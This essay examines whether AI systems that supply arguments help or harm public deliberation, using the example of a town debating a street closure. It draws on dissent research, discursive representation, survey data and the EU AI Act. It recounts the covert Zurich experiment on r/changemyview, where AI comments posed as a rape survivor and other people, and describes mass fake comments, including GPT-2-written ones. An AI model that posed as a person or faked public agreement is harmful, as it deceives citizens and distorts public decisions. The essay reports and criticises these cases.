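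In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tried to make the devil's advocate more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who secretly worked for the researchers and typed from a script. In one condition, she presented the scripted view as her own. In the other three, she played devil's advocate, and participants either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it.

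Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates did better than the others, even though one apparently believed what they were arguing.

The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, so these experiments show the value of dissent that listeners believe is sincere, whether or not it is. An AI that hid what it was might therefore stimulate as much thought as a sincere person, while one that disclosed it might work only as well as a devil's advocate. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include an AI. Spirituality & Health suggests that people engage less with a devil's advocate because they can't persuade someone who is playing a part. A chatbot may concede a point when a resident presses it, but that doesn't mean anyone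 in the town has changed their mind.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment in which 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. The members of each group either already agreed or already disagreed about the best option, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

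Assigned dissent can still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Assigned dissent may work best where some real disagreement exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups deciding how to divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing option when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

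An AI might avoid one weakness of human devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites research in which people struggled to argue for things they didn't believe, so their counterarguments were superficial. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any position. But Nemeth and her colleagues kept the words the same and still found a difference, so better arguments would solve only part of the problem.

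### Nobody to answer for it

In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a chapter on AI and deliberation, Sharoff (2026) points out that language models learn from texts people wrote for a purpose but have no such purposes of their own. Readers still tend to treat a model's output as something somebody meant.

Whether a participant holds an argument matters when one of its claims turns out to be false. If a builder says that only four people use the last bus, his neighbours can ask how he knows, and will trust him less if he made it up. They can ask a bot the same question, but only the council or company that runs it has a reputation to lose, and only if residents know who that is.

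A model doesn't have to live with a town's decision, so the town doesn't owe it an answer as it does the people affected. Answering a model's argument therefore makes the decision more legitimate only if someone affected holds that argument, or would after hearing it.

### Reasons that stand without a speaker

An argument may lack supporters only because nobody taking part has thought of it. If a chatbot points out that fire engines need a way through the closed street, the council should check the width of the barriers, even though no resident has mentioned fire engines and the chatbot has no stake in the outcome.

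In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) argue that democracies should represent discourses as well as people. They define a discourse as a shared way of understanding an issue, including what exists, who can act and what motivates them. In criminal justice, for example, one discourse treats crime as a rational choice and another treats it as a product of social conditions. They propose a "Chamber of Discourses", in which every relevant discourse would have a capable representative, however few people hold it.

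Their main reason is that policies improve when people criticise them from every direction. That requires each point of view to be present, but not in proportion to its support. Proportional representation could do harm, because a forum with a large majority on one side may move towards an extreme. They add that a forum might benefit from a point of view that nobody holds, and give the example of the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, whose job was to argue against proposed saints.

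Random selection can easily miss a rare discourse. If 5 per cent of the town's residents see the street as the porter does, a random panel of 15 has a 46 per cent chance of including none of them. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore suggest finding representatives with a technique called Q methodology:

1. Researchers collect 35 to 60 statements about the issue.
2. Several hundred people sort the statements from those they most agree with to those they most disagree with.
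3. A statistical procedure called factor analysis identifies a small number of typical ways of sorting them, which the researchers interpret as discourses.
4. Each person receives a score for how closely their own sorting matches each discourse, and those with the highest scores become candidates to represent it.

A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses, one of which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people whose views most closely matched that discourse were a student and a construction worker who said he didn't care about politics. Choosing people by age or occupation would not reliably have found them.

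Dryzek and Niemeyer's argument is a good one for letting a bot raise points that few people support, but a weaker one for letting a model compose them, because their proposed representatives are people who hold the discourse and can explain it, defend it or change their minds. They also worry that their method could give power to social scientists who answer to nobody, and whoever writes a bot's list of arguments has the same kind of power.

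The political theorist Robert Goodin starts from the problem that everyone cannot talk to everyone else. He writes that arrangements that let all citizens speak without ensuring that officials listen "guarantee everyone a voice but no one a hearing". Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, explains Goodin's proposal of "deliberation within", in which people weigh reasons in their own minds and imagine themselves in the place of others. A small assembly can then consider absent people, including those who live elsewhere or are not yet born. Goodin means this to supplement discussion, not replace it.

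In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer found some evidence that private reflection matters. In a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue, jurors' attitudes changed more while they received information than during formal discussion. This was only one jury, and people probably have most to learn at the beginning, so the order of the two stages may explain part of the difference.

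Goodin's *Reflective Democracy* suggests imagining what people one has heard or read about would say about a proposal. A chatbot could help someone who has never met a night worker imagine what one would say. But if everyone uses the same chatbot, they may all imagine the same night worker with the same complaints, and feel no need to talk to a real one.

### Which arguments need a person behind them?

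Whether an argument needs someone to hold it depends on what gives it force. The table sorts some arguments about the street accordingly.

| Argument | What gives it force | What a model can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engines need a way through | Anyone can measure the street | The argument itself |
| The council promised traders two years' notice | Anyone can look up the promise | The argument, with the record |
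| Workers' safety matters more than shoppers' convenience | People accept the principle when they think about it | The principle, for people to judge |
| "A car followed me when I walked home at two" | It happened to the speaker | A question to ask night workers |
| Most night workers oppose the closure | Real night workers hold that opinion | A summary of a real survey |

The first two arguments would be just as good if they were anonymous. The third is harder to judge because it rests on a principle. Some residents may find that they agree with a model-generated principle. But if they all consider it carefully and reject it, the council has little reason to act on it, unless it protects someone who can't take part, such as a small child.

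Testimony differs from argument because the speaker's experience is the evidence. A model has no experience to report, but it can ask participants about theirs, for example whether they have had trouble getting home at night. Mill also distinguishes knowing a truth from feeling its force. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he writes that people can't realise the full meaning of many truths until they have experienced them, though hearing from people who understand them helps.

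AI can also help people contribute arguments they do hold. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, between 92 and 96 per cent of sentences needed simplifying. Sharoff suggests that models could also turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. The porter would still need to check the result, because a paragraph about "transport provision" could leave out the walk home.

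### When people know that AI is involved

A discussion may lose some participants when a bot adds arguments to it, if people avoid discussions that involve AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,850 German adults in February 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, region and education.

Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from a list of twelve. The tasks included summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, checking facts and presenting alternative perspectives through role play. In three of the descriptions, chosen at random, AI did the task, and in the other three humans did. After each description, people rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected.

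| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

These percentages count ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. On the full scale, AI lowered average willingness by 0.30 points. People were especially reluctant to have AI process information and arguments, which many academics consider its most promising uses. However, they rated AI and human fact-checkers similarly.

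Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked the 761 people who had shown almost no interest in at least one AI-run format to explain why. In their answers, which a language model sorted, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and small or absent among those who saw it as beneficial and low in risk.

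The behavioural experiments seem to conflict with the survey, but the survey asked people whether they would join a discussion, while the experiments measured what people did after joining one, usually for pay. In the experiments, participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to a human mediator's, and labelling ArgumentBot as an AI made no clear difference to how many arguments people mentioned.

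Suppose a town invites 1,000 residents and they act as the survey answers suggest. About 474 would join a discussion run by people, and 400 would join one run by AI. All 400 might enjoy it and mention more arguments than they otherwise would, but the town would have almost one-sixth fewer participants than if people had run the discussion. An experiment that recruited only from the 400 would not detect this loss.

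The real loss could be smaller or larger. People often say they would attend a meeting and then stay at home, and those who try an AI system may come to like it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not have participants try one, and attitudes in Germany may differ from those elsewhere. Their figures matter most when the people who stay away hold arguments that others don't. For example, a discussion of AI in healthcare would suffer badly if it put off the people who trust AI least.

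### The experiment on r/changemyview

Organisers could avoid losing these people by hiding the AI, but doing so can damage trust, as a case on the Reddit forum r/changemyview shows. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for several months, breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

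The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,000 comments. In some, the model wrote as if it were, for example, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For others, a second model estimated the age, gender, location and politics of the person who had posted the opinion, so that the reply could be tailored to that person. A draft of the study reported that the AI comments earned deltas several times as often as human ones did.

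The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Many users were angry that they had confided in strangers who did not exist. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer condemned the experiment and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

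The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. The second point is probably true, and it fits Nemeth's finding that apparent sincerity affects how people respond. But the invented survivors were offering testimony, which is worthless unless somebody lived through what it describes. Because of the deception, real survivors who post on the forum may also face readers who wonder whether a program wrote their comments.

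### Faking agreement and faking variety

The Zurich team wanted to study persuasion, but someone trying to influence a decision could use the same tools to make one opinion look like many. People were already faking wide support in this way before language models were widely available.

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not given permission. A 19-year-old student submitted more than 7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

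Some of the fakes were designed to look varied. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments supporting repeal that software had generated from a single template by swapping words and phrases for synonyms. A search for identical texts would have missed most of them.

Language models make such disguises much more convincing. In 2019, the Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2, an early model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments that the federal website received. People Weiss tested could not reliably tell them from human comments. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

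Fake agreement works partly because people tend to treat sources that depend on one another as if they were independent, which Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose a councillor thinks closing the street is as likely to hurt trade as not, and each letter-writer is right 60 per cent of the time. Five independent letters predicting a loss of trade should raise the councillor's estimate of that risk to 88 per cent. If one person wrote all five, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent.

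Repetition may be persuasive even when everyone can see who is doing the repeating. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite an experiment by Weaver and colleagues in which the weight of a message depended more on how often listeners heard it than on how many people expressed it.

Someone can also fake variety in the arguments themselves. A trader could ask a chatbot for thirty different arguments against closing the street and post each under a different name. Every measure of the range of arguments would rise, and some of the arguments might be good. But readers would believe that thirty neighbours had each found a problem, and the council would have thirty claims to investigate.

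A council can limit the damage by assessing the range of arguments separately from their popularity. It can merge repeated arguments and examine each one once to find out what it should consider. It can survey a random sample of residents to find out how many agree, since comments that anyone can submit are a poor guide to this even when they are all real. The trader could still waste the council's time with thirty weak arguments, though limiting submissions from each verified account would help.

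### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers disclosure in Article 50. Three of its duties matter for public debate:

- Providers of chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. This does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing.
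- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI produced it. This does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the second duty, on marking. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to shorten this extension to 2 December 2026. Anyone who has to comply should check that date in the final text. The extension does not cover the other two duties.

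These rules leave large gaps. The third duty does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a resident can send the council a letter without disclosing that a chatbot wrote it. A campaign group does not have to label its AI-generated articles if its staff review them and the group accepts responsibility for them. Software may be able to detect the mark in a text, but readers may not notice it, and rewording can remove it.

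A label also doesn't show who is behind a message or how many others they have sent. Five hundred honestly labelled comments could come from one company. A label doesn't have to show where the argument came from either, so ArgumentBot, which delivers experts' arguments, could carry the same label as a chatbot that makes up its own.

Organisers can add a note themselves saying where an argument came from. A message about the last bus could include "Three night workers raised this in the council's survey" or "A language model suggested this, and no resident has confirmed it". Either note is quick to read, and residents who see the latter will know that someone still needs to check.
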